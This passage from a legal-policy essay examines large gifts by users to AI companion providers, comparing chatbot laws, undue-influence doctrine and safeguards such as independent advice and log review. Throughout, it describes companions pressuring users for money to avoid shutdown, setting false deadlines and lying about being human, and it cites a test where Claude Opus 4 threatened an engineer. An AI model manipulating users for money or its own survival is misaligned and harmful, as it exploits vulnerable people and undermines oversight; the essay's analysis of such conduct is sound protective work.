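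If the teacher had stayed in England, the closest rule would be in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. It bans aggressive commercial practices, which include exploiting a position of power over a consumer to pressure her. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the ban. Because the ban concerns the promotion and supply of products, it would readily apply to a fee for preserving a companion. It fits a gift made for nothing in return less easily, though a regulator could argue that the appeal was part of how the provider sold its service.

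### California and New York

Both states have laws written specifically for companion chatbots, but neither law regulates requests for money.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Telling adults that they are talking to software | Required if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot human | Required at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and every three hours if it continues |
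| Suicide and self-harm | The operator must have a protocol, publish it and refer users to crisis services | The companion must have a protocol to detect warning signs and refer users to crisis services |
| Enforcement | An injured person can sue for her actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |
| Pressure to spend or give | Nothing | Nothing |

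The gap in California is surprising because the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), an analysis written before the vote, presented the bill as a response to "emotional manipulation risks". An early version would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging more use, but legislators removed that duty. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), as enacted, lets injured users sue only for a breach of its own provisions, and a companion that begged the teacher for money every night would not breach any of them. The Act leaves other laws in place, so she could still turn to California's rules on the financial abuse of older people.

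California's law also defines companion chatbots more broadly than New York's, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, because its definition depends on whether a system can meet a user's social needs. *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) covers systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue, and it exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance. Joe Alary's AImee, which he made from ChatGPT, might therefore count as a companion in California but not in New York.

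Disclosure would not help the teacher much, since she has always known that her companion is software. Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* describes research by Sandra Matz in which people were just as likely to be persuaded by a message when they knew an AI had written it. The article also reports that Clare Huntington, a law professor at Columbia, worries less about people mistaking a chatbot for a human than about people becoming attached to chatbots as they do to other people.

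Later proposals in both states concentrate on children. The California Senate Judiciary Committee has considered a bill to widen the protections for minors, and a New York State Senate bill would ban companion features considered unsafe for minors. The Federal Trade Commission also focuses on young people in its inquiry into companion chatbots, but it is asking companies how they make money from users' engagement, and the answers could be useful to adult donors too.

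### China

China's rules address emotional influence more directly. The Interim Measures on human-like AI services, issued by five agencies in April 2026, took effect on July 15. The measures cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Providers must take steps against addiction and give extra protection to minors and elderly users. Article 19 requires providers to give users a convenient way to leave, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. A companion that ignores or argues with a user's goodbye may conflict with the spirit of that article.

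The public draft of December 2025 came closer to addressing gifts. It would have forbidden providers to use algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or emotional traps to induce users to make unreasonable decisions. It would also have required them to alert an older user's emergency contact if the user's life, health or property was in danger. A provider that saw a 71-year-old about to transfer most of her savings might therefore have had to alert her emergency contact.

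The draft's ban is not law, and it was too broad, because an official could call almost any gift to a chatbot company unreasonable. According to *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), the final Measures still treat human-like inducement as the central risk. They may therefore cover emotional pressure to give, depending largely on how regulators interpret inducement.

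The Measures could also miss some vulnerable donors. In a Chinese law article, Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) criticise the Measures for using a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable, and propose also considering a user's mental state. A recently bereaved man of 45 might need more protection from a companion's appeals than a cheerful woman of 75.

### What AI developers promise

Two leading developers have published stricter rules for their own models than most legislatures have. Under the late-2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, a model must not steer users towards an agenda of its own or adopt extra goals, such as raising revenue for OpenAI or another AI company, avoiding shutdown, or accumulating resources. A ChatGPT companion that decided to beg its user for money to save itself would break several of these rules. The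 model should also support a user's ties with other people, even if she sees it as a companion.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows the model to appeal to someone's emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should treat that as a sign that something is wrong. Claude may offer emotional support, but should care whether the user has other support. The constitution permits reliance that the person would endorse on reflection, a standard close to Christman's test of autonomy. Businesses that build products on Claude may not use it to manipulate users against their interests through false urgency, emotional exploitation or threats. Claude should also be willing to refuse power that it shouldn't have, which would be a reason to decline permanent control of the teacher's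 bank account.

These rules are company commitments and give a donor no rights. If a model breaks its constitution, she can't sue over the breach, and the company can rewrite the document whenever it likes. Models also don't always follow such rules. In Anthropic's own tests, for example, Claude Opus 4 threatened a fictional engineer. The rules don't bind a provider that builds its companion on another company's openly available model. They also restrict only what a model may ask for, so the company can still keep a large unsolicited gift.

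A company's published rules for its AI could still help a donor indirectly. If the company advertised that its AI would never pressure anyone for money, and the AI did, a regulator could treat the advertisement as misleading. The published rule would also make it hard for the company to claim that it couldn't have foreseen the risk.

### Could attachment be a product defect?

People who sue chatbot companies usually combine several claims, such as defective design, failure to warn, and negligence in not adding reasonable safeguards, Baker McKenzie reports. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product-liability claims against Character.AI over her son's suicide. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The companies later settled, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

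Product liability is attractive for cases of unintended influence because it doesn't depend on the company's intent. *The Law of Attachment* describes work by New York University professor Catherine Sharkey showing that it has long adapted to new technologies by making manufacturers answer for foreseeable harm. Huntington builds on this work, arguing that the law should also consider a user's continuing emotional relationship with a companion. The teacher could argue that the provider knew users became attached, and that a safer design would have cost little because it only had to stop the companion from asking for money.

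A donor who lost only money would have difficulty suing under product liability law, which mainly covers injury and damage to property. Courts are reluctant to extend it to purely financial losses. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to software placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It covers medically diagnosed psychological harm, but not financial loss alone.

Browning describes the case of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef whose thinking was impaired after a stroke. He exchanged messages with a Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie", which told him it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. He set out to meet her, fell on the way and died three days later. His family could at least argue that a defective product had led to a physical injury. If the same lie had persuaded him to send his savings instead, a product liability claim would have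 been much harder to make.

Huntington proposes borrowing from family law, which protects people in intimate relationships where one side has more power, though she doesn't want the law to treat chatbots as spouses. She would have regulators ask whether users can detach, whether the company tells them that the empathy is synthetic, and whether the system guards against excessive reliance and coercion. She argues that a company that builds a product to win people's trust takes on duties of care towards them.

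A duty of care could require the provider to send a donor to an independent adviser before accepting £250,000, whether or not it encouraged the gift. That would deal with unintended influence better than Article 5 does, because nobody would have to find a manipulative message. But a general duty of care might make companies so nervous that they made their chatbots cold, which would hurt people who get comfort from them. Limiting the duty to offers of large sums would avoid most of this problem.

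### When the provider doesn't get the money

Conduct rules are weakest when the gift goes to a third party. Article 5 applies regardless of who benefits, so a companion that lied to the teacher to get £250,000 for an AI welfare foundation could break it just as easily. But the provider would pay any fine, despite having gained nothing, and the foundation wouldn't break Article 5 merely by accepting the money. To recover it, the teacher would have to rely on the law of undue influence or mistake.

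The AI Act may also fail to cover a relative who uses the companion to influence a donor. Its duties on users of AI systems do not apply to individuals acting for purely personal purposes. The Commission says that crimes are never purely personal, so a nephew who had the companion lie to the teacher to defraud her would not be exempt. If he instructed it to praise him to her every evening, he would probably be exempt, even though a court might well undo the gift that followed.

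## Who should have to prove that a gift was free, and what would prove it?

A regulator can fine a company for how its AI treats people, but someone has to prove how a particular gift came about before it can be undone. Under English law's ordinary presumption of undue influence, the retired teacher must first show that she trusted the recipient, and the provider can reply that she trusted only her AI companion. A special presumption would remove that step by having courts presume undue influence whenever a provider received a large gift from a user of its AI. The provider would then have to prove that the donor acted freely.

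No legislature appears to have adopted such a rule for AI. Several American states have one for people who draft wills or look after elderly donors, and those states' experience gives some idea of how a rule for AI might work.

### Why the provider should have to prove it

The provider usually has far better evidence than the donor. It stores the conversations, knows what it instructed the companion to do, and can test whether the model tends to ask for money. The teacher may remember only a few striking conversations, and if she has died, her son may know nothing about them. Horton and Weisbord (2021) point out in *Inheritance Crimes* that the usual grounds for challenging a will or gift depend on a dead person's state of mind.

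The ordinary rules also do little to deter misconduct. In the ACTEC Foundation's podcast *The New Undue Influence*, Reid Weisbord explains that a person who obtains money by undue influence keeps it if nobody sues, and may lose little more than the gift and the cost of defending the case if somebody does. A company with many users has even less to fear. If it pressures 100 users into giving £50,000 each, and five of them sue and win, it repays £250,000 and keeps £4.75 million. Even if it had to pay those five twice what they gave, it would keep £4.5 million.

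*The Unbearable Narrowness of Undue Influence* (Keren, 2023) would extend the doctrine much further, to all manipulative contracts, including those that people enter because of digital manipulation. A presumption limited to large gifts would not apply to ordinary subscriptions.

The burden of proof probably shouldn't fall on an unconnected AI welfare foundation either. The foundation has no access to the teacher's conversations and did not design the companion, so the main reasons for placing the burden on the provider don't apply to it.

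### California's rule for drafters and carers

In 1992 the *Los Angeles Times* revealed that a lawyer, James Gunderson, had obtained millions from elderly clients by writing himself into their estate plans. California's legislature passed a law in response within a year and extended it to carers in 1997, according to McWilliam's *Toward a New Generation of "Caregiver Statutes"* (2024). The current version, *Probate Code section 21380*, presumes fraud or undue influence when a document makes a gift to certain people.

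| Who receives the gift | Can the recipient rebut the presumption? |
|---|---|
| The person who drafted the document, or that person's close relatives, household, employees or law partners | No |
| Someone in a position of trust who wrote out the document or had it written out | Yes, by clear and convincing evidence |
| A carer of a dependent adult who signed the document while receiving care, or within 90 days before or after | Yes, by clear and convincing evidence |
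| A carer who began to live with or married the dependent adult, if the gift came within six months | Yes, by clear and convincing evidence |

Recipients who try to rebut the presumption and fail must pay all the costs of the case. *California § 21382* exempts small gifts and most gifts to relatives and people who live with the donor. The Code also exempts a gift if an independent lawyer has advised the donor in private and certified that the gift does not appear to result from undue influence.

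RMO Lawyers' *Probate Code Section 21362* reproduces a list of the services that count as care under this law, which includes "companionship". A company that sells AI companions might therefore be a carer, but only if the donor is a dependent adult who receives the service because of her dependency. People of 65 or over are dependent, roughly, if they can't meet their basic needs, or if mental deficits make it hard for them to manage money or resist pressure. The teacher is too capable to qualify. A woman with dementia whose family installed an AI companion for her would have a better argument that the company was her carer.

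The rule on drafters could matter more if the companion wrote a clause leaving money to its provider. In the California Court of Appeal's *Estate of Bevacqua* (2014), a person named Sanchez had dictated the terms of a will to a typist. The trial court treated Sanchez as the drafter because there was no evidence that Bevacqua had given the typist independent directions. The opinion is unpublished, so it isn't a precedent, but it suggests a sensible distinction between choosing a will's terms and typing them. The provider resembles Sanchez if the companion proposed the gift and chose its terms, while the companion was closer to the typist if the teacher decided everything and asked for help with the wording.

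Lawyers face strict limits because they control the document and are supposed to protect the client. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid a lawyer to solicit a substantial gift from a client, or to draft a document that gives the lawyer one, unless the lawyer and client are related. English courts don't bar such gifts outright. In *Wintle v Nye* (1959), a solicitor had drafted a complicated will that left him most of an elderly client's estate. The House of Lords held that the solicitor bore a heavy burden of proving that she understood and approved the will.

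Unlike a lawyer, a provider hasn't promised to put the teacher's interests first, so an absolute ban would be hard to justify. A rule like California's for carers seems more suitable. It would presume that the gift wasn't free unless the provider proved otherwise.

Other states set different limits. McWilliam notes that Nevada's law covers any transfer for less than market value, while Missouri exempts gifts below 5% of the donor's assets. The National Law Review's *New Illinois Statute Creates Presumption Invalidity to Transfers to Caregivers* explains that the Illinois presumption starts at $20,000 and covers only transfers at death. A rule for AI companions would have to cover lifetime gifts, since those can leave the donor poor. It could borrow Missouri's 5% threshold, so that a wealthy user could give £500 without needing a lawyer.

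### Do the American rules work?

David Horton and Reid Weisbord studied 6,817 probate and trust cases in California. They found 175 disputes over undue influence, 100 of which used one of the state's newer tools: the special presumptions, claims for elder abuse, and requests for double damages and lawyers' fees. Only nine disputes reached a verdict, and the person accused won eight.

Another 121 disputes settled, and the researchers could read the terms of 57 of them. For each, they calculated the challenger's settlement as a share of what she would have received by winning at trial. According to Jotwell's review of the study, that share averaged 51.9% for challengers who used the newer tools and 31.5% for the rest, a difference of about $20,000 on a $100,000 claim.

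So the new laws seem to give challengers more bargaining power, but this doesn't show that the right people are winning. Challengers with better evidence may have been more likely to use the new laws. An honest carer might settle because she can't afford to lose. A large AI company could better afford to fight, but it might settle to keep embarrassing conversations out of court.

### The complaint that the doctrine protects families

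Spivack (2010) argues in *Why the Testamentary Doctrine of Undue Influence Should Be Abolished* that courts claim to protect people's freedom to leave their money as they wish, but protect relatives from outsiders instead. She traces this to seventeenth-century English judges, who spoke openly of preferring a dead man's "Name and Blood" to strangers. In her view, modern courts enforce similar preferences by asking, in vague terms, whether the person acted freely.

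She tests her argument on a case that seems to count against it. Roger Jacobs befriended Rose Lakatosh, an elderly woman estranged from her family, and visited her at least once a day. Lakatosh gave him a power of attorney and left him all but $1,000 of her $268,000 estate. He used the power to transfer about $128,000 to himself and a girlfriend, while Lakatosh lived in squalor. The court refused to enforce the will.

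Spivack replies that the doctrine did not protect Lakatosh while Jacobs was taking her money. She also doubts that relatives who had abandoned Lakatosh deserved the estate more than Jacobs, whom Lakatosh had called an angel of mercy. Spivack's first point is more persuasive, because Jacobs neglected Lakatosh while emptying her bank account and so is a poor example of an unfairly treated friend.

*In re Kaufmann's Will* is better evidence for her view. Robert Kaufmann, a painter who had inherited a share of a jewellery business, met Walter Weiss in New York in the late 1940s. They lived together from 1949 until Kaufmann died in a fire in 1959. McWilliam describes them as same-sex partners, though Weiss denied a sexual relationship. Kaufmann's last will left Weiss almost everything, and his brothers challenged it.

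In 1951, Kaufmann wrote his family a letter explaining an earlier will in Weiss's favour. He said that Weiss had given him the courage to paint and to have a healthy sex life, and asked who could deserve his gratitude more. In *Will of Kaufmann* (1964), New York's Appellate Division called this gratitude "utterly unreal" and treated the letter as evidence that Weiss dominated him. The court upheld a jury's finding of undue influence.

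There was real evidence against Weiss. He could draw on all of Kaufmann's bank accounts, and the post went through him. The cook testified that Weiss sometimes made Kaufmann sign papers without reading them. On his advice, Kaufmann put $120,000 into a business run by Weiss's brother and lost all of it. Weiss also lied about what he knew of the wills.

But the majority compared the will with one it considered natural, which would have favoured brothers and nephews. It even counted the men's "proximity to the point of oneness" against the will, although between a husband and wife the same closeness would have been the obvious reason for the gift. Justice Witmer, dissenting, thought the verdict rested on suspicion and "moral indignation", and pointed out that Kaufmann had acted consistently with his letter for eight years.

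A donor might get the same reaction if she wrote that her AI companion had given her the courage to leave the house. A judge who thinks the relationship isn't real may decide that her gratitude isn't real either.

However, the jury found for Kaufmann's brothers even though the trial judge applied no presumption and left the whole burden of proof on them. So unconventional donors would still be exposed to prejudice without a presumption, though a presumption would make that prejudice easier for relatives to exploit.

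A carefully written rule could reduce the danger. It should depend on whether the provider controls the companion and gets the money, not on how odd the donor's motive is or how deserving her relatives are. McWilliam reports that in Maine, only the elderly donor can invoke the presumption, and only while she is alive. If a rule for AI followed Maine's, the teacher could use it to recover her own money, but her son couldn't use it after her death to override a choice she had never regretted. However, a provider might keep money from a donor who died before she realised what had happened.

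The Californian study also weakens the historical complaint, since challengers from the donor's family did no better than others. But the cases came from San Francisco and Alameda counties, which are probably more accepting of unusual relationships than most places. The finding is also about human partners, so we can't infer from it how a jury would regard somebody who loves a chatbot.

Spivack's objection to the search for free will can be answered in part. She discusses Aquinas's view that even an act done out of fear is in a sense voluntary, as when a man hands his watch to an armed robber to save his life. If courts had to find a choice that nobody had influenced, they would never find one. But a provider could rebut the presumption by proving ordinary facts, such as that the donor knew who would own the money, that the companion told her no lies about the gift, and that she could refuse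 without losing the companion.

### The complaint that it insults donors

A healthy woman who has thought hard about AI welfare may resent a rule that presumes somebody else made up her mind. Boyle's *Undoing Undue Influence* (2024) proposes that courts stop examining the influenced person's vulnerability. If a rule for AI took this approach, the teacher wouldn't have to describe herself as lonely or gullible, and her relatives couldn't call witnesses to say she was. The dispute would focus on what the provider and its companion did.

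The rule would then resemble the limits on lawyers accepting gifts from clients. A solicitor who sends a client to someone else for advice before accepting her gift does not imply that she is feeble.

This doesn't remove the practical burden. A competent donor would have to pay for advice or wait, and some providers would refuse her money. California's carer law shows that such a rule can easily cover people it shouldn't. Horton (2008) criticised an earlier version for defining carers too broadly. In *Bernard v Foley* (2006), the Supreme Court of California applied that version to friends who had looked after a dying woman. The legislature later exempted many unpaid friends, as Lake County News' *The amended law on gifts to unrelated caregivers* describes, but *Probate Code section 21362* generally requires the friendship to have begun at least 90 days before the care.

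The standard of proof matters too. Spivack cites a Delaware judge who feared that a person who had to prove the absence of undue influence would rarely succeed. California makes this harder still by requiring clear and convincing evidence. The ordinary English civil standard requires only that a fact be more likely than not. That seems fairer for gifts to AI providers, if the provider produces its records. A provider usually has a transcript of everything its AI said to the donor, which few honest friends would have of their own conversations.

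### If the digital mind deserves support

Suppose the companion has experiences, and the teacher's money is keeping it running. If a court orders the provider to repay £250,000, the provider might switch the companion off, although it has done nothing wrong. The companion can't give evidence on its own behalf, and nobody in court has a duty to speak for it.

*Private Caregiver Presumption For Elder Caregivers* (O'Brien, 2023) offers a loose precedent for favouring a digital mind that cared for the giver. O'Brien wants the law to presume that carers can claim against the estate of the person they looked after, if their care benefited the estate and they lost something by providing it. One could argue that a digital mind that comforted someone every day for two years has earned something too. The comparison is imperfect, because O'Brien's carers have suffered a loss, and it is unclear what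 a digital mind loses by talking.

A digital mind's need or merit doesn't make a gift to it free, just as a good cause doesn't make a forced donation voluntary. If the mind has a strong moral claim to support, that claim may be against its maker or the public, and there is no obvious reason why the user who loves it most should have to meet it.

A court could still give the companion modest protection by ordering the provider to keep it running until the case ended, and by not making the provider repay money it had already spent on upkeep as the donor wished. The provider could also prove that the teacher's gift was free, if it was.

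Some free gifts would still fail because the evidence had disappeared. If digital minds can gain as much from money as Shulman and Bostrom suggest, those mistakes could deprive them of a great deal. Without a presumption, more donors who had been manipulated would lose out because they couldn't prove it. The teacher can certainly suffer a loss, but it is highly uncertain at present whether any companion can, so it is better for the provider to bear the risk. That judgement should change if there were good evidence that companions had interests of their own. A good system of safeguards would reduce both kinds of mistake.

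### Precautions before the donor pays

It is much better to check a gift before the money moves. The Illinois State Bar Association (2014) reports that, in lawyers' experience, the money is almost always gone by the time families try to recover improper gifts. Undue influence is also easier to see while it is happening. California Courts (2024) reports that workers who protect vulnerable adults encounter it as a continuing process, while probate courts see a finished transaction. Precautions taken before the transfer would also give an honest provider the evidence it might need later.

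**Independent advice** informs the donor and provides a private chance to refuse. In *Etridge*, the House of Lords set out what a solicitor should do for a wife whose home will secure her husband's debts. The solicitor should see her without her husband, explain the documents and the risk in plain language, tell her she has a choice, and check that she wants to go ahead. The bank must give the solicitor the necessary financial information. In the teacher's case, the provider would likewise have to disclose who would own the money, how the money would be spent, and whether the provider could still retire the companion.

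Lord Nicholls recognised that someone can fully understand a gift and still make it under undue influence. Kaufmann's last will shows how legal advice can fail to protect against this. Lloyd Garrison, a reputable lawyer, sent Kaufmann five pages of questions about the people he was cutting out, but suggested he consider them with Weiss. Garrison and Kaufmann never met to discuss the changes, and the signing took about 20 minutes. The teacher's solicitor would make the same mistake if he sent her home to discuss the gift with her companion.

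Several private meetings would be more reliable. An opinion published by New York Courts describes a lawyer named Snow, whose client's nephews wanted her to change her will in their favour. Snow visited the client four times, and each time she told him that she didn't want to change it.

**A period without the AI** tests whether the donor's decision depends on continuing influence. The *Kaufmann* judges contrasted their case with *Marx v McGlynn*, in which a woman made a will in favour of her spiritual adviser. When she signed it, he was in Europe and she was living with her sister in New York. The will stood, although their relationship had raised a presumption against him.

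A three-week break might be long enough to be informative, but nobody has tested how long a companion's influence takes to weaken. The teacher might secretly keep using it. She might also miss it so much that she became more eager to pay, so her adviser should ask why she still wants to give. The provider must promise to keep the companion and its memories intact, or the break would itself become a threat.

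**A waiting period** guards against haste. The effect of one persuasive conversation on giving seems to fade, and a giver who has to wait can't be rushed by a false deadline. But waiting does little if the teacher keeps talking to the companion every evening. It is also weak evidence on its own, as Dennis Pritler's gift to his neighbour showed, because he considered the gift for a long time but had no advice.

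**Payment in stages** limits the damage of a mistake. The teacher could pay £25,000 a year for ten years, with the right to stop at any time. If she changed her mind after three payments, she would have lost £75,000 and kept the other £175,000. She would also lose less if the provider went bankrupt.

Each payment in a series may look too small to need checking, but the total can gradually grow, as it did with Henry Morley's gifts to his travelling companion. So a court or regulator should add the payments together when it decides whether a gift is large. The provider should also have to stop collecting unless the donor renews her consent, because a standing order can easily continue after she has lost interest in the companion.

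**A ban on solicitation** addresses the provider's conflict of interest. The companion could not ask for money, hint that it needed any, or praise other users for giving. If the teacher asked what its upkeep cost, it could tell her and refer her to an independent source for any other questions. The ban would have to cover the company's emails too.

A companion could fairly easily break such a ban without making an obvious request, for example by often mentioning how frightened it is of being switched off. The absence of a request also doesn't prove that a gift was free. Susan Osborn never asked Pritler for his savings, and the provider might benefit from an attachment that it had cultivated for two years without mentioning money.

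**A human adviser who has read the chat logs** could find influence the donor hasn't noticed. None of the other precautions directly examines how her wish arose. An adviser who found that the companion had deflected her doubts could show her the passages and ask her Christman's question.

The adviser would have a lot to read. If the teacher and her companion exchanged 5,000 words a day for two years, they produced about 3.65 million words. At 250 words a minute, an adviser would need 243 hours to read them, and at £200 an hour the bill would be nearly £49,000. Searching for mentions of money, death, loneliness and her son's name would be much cheaper, but could miss months of subtle encouragement. Another AI could select passages for the adviser, as long as it was not supplied by the company receiving the gift. The adviser should also read some passages chosen at random to find out what the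 search missed.

### What the logs could show a court

Horton and Weisbord's problem of the dead witness is especially clear in *Kaufmann*. A temporary secretary remembered Weiss calling Kaufmann into his office to talk about Kaufmann's will, then closing the door. She also remembered a file about the will, but nobody could find the file after Kaufmann's death. The jury had to infer what the men had said to each other from letters, bank records and the impressions of people outside the room.

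The equivalent conversation with a chatbot may be recorded in full. The record could show who first suggested the gift, what the companion said about the money, and whether the teacher wanted to give before the companion encouraged her. It could help an honest provider as much as a cheated donor. If the teacher had proposed the gift herself and the companion had repeatedly told her to ask her solicitor, the provider would have the kind of evidence Osborn never had.

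The logs wouldn't be enough by themselves. They contain what the teacher typed, which may differ from what she believed, and they leave out her conversations with everybody else. A court would also need the provider's hidden instructions to the companion and its records of which model was running. An expert could then test the same model with invented users and measure how often it steered them towards a gift. Courts can't run this kind of test on a human fortune-hunter. The test would be less useful if the provider had already retired the model.

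The provider holds the records, so it could delete them or produce only the flattering parts. A special presumption would help, because a provider that lost the records would have more trouble proving that the gift was free. The teacher should also keep her own copy.

Using the donor's conversations as evidence would seriously invade her privacy. Two years of intimate conversation may include her health, her sexual feelings, and her friends' secrets. If her son sued after her death, he might read everything she had said about him. Kaufmann wrote his letter so that his family would understand him, but judges later discussed his sex life in a published opinion. Some donors would rather abandon a gift than risk this, and others might stop speaking freely to a companion that helps them.

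A confidential adviser could limit how much of the donor's logs is exposed by reading only the relevant parts and signing a short certificate, like the one independent lawyers sign in California. The logs could stay sealed unless somebody challenged the gift, in which case a judge could inspect the disputed passages and decide which ones the parties needed to see. The provider should not be free to publish the donor's secrets just because it has to defend itself. Some risk would remain, because somebody has to store the logs for years and a thief could steal them.

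### Two gifts of £250,000

In both versions of the gift, the retired teacher is 71, has £400,000, loves her companion, and thinks there is some chance it is conscious.

In one version, she raises the idea herself after reading about AI welfare. The companion tells her it can't advise on gifts to its provider. The provider refers her to a solicitor of her choice and promises to keep the companion running whatever she decides. The solicitor sees her twice, with her phone in another room, and explains that the company will own the money. An adviser reads the relevant logs and finds one exchange in which the companion exaggerated how much it needed her. He shows it to her, and she laughs and says she never believed it.

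She spends three weeks without the companion and argues about the gift with her son, who still thinks it foolish. She then agrees to pay £25,000 a year for ten years, and can stop whenever she likes. If she later asked an English court to order her payments returned, her son's disapproval would make little difference, and the provider would have a good chance of keeping the money even if the court presumed undue influence.

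In the other version, the companion first mentions the fund on a night when she can't sleep. Over the next month it tells her that only she can save it, and that the fund closes on Friday. The provider recommends a solicitor, who speaks to her for 15 minutes by video and never asks about the companion. She pays the whole sum on Thursday. When she asks for her money back six months later, the provider says it has deleted the logs, but her own copy includes the message about Friday.

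A court would probably set this gift aside. The false deadline might be enough to establish misrepresentation, and the solicitor's certificate would be weak evidence that she had decided freely. A special presumption would matter most if she had kept no copy of the conversations that led to the gift, because the provider would then have to explain a gift of five-eighths of her savings without them.
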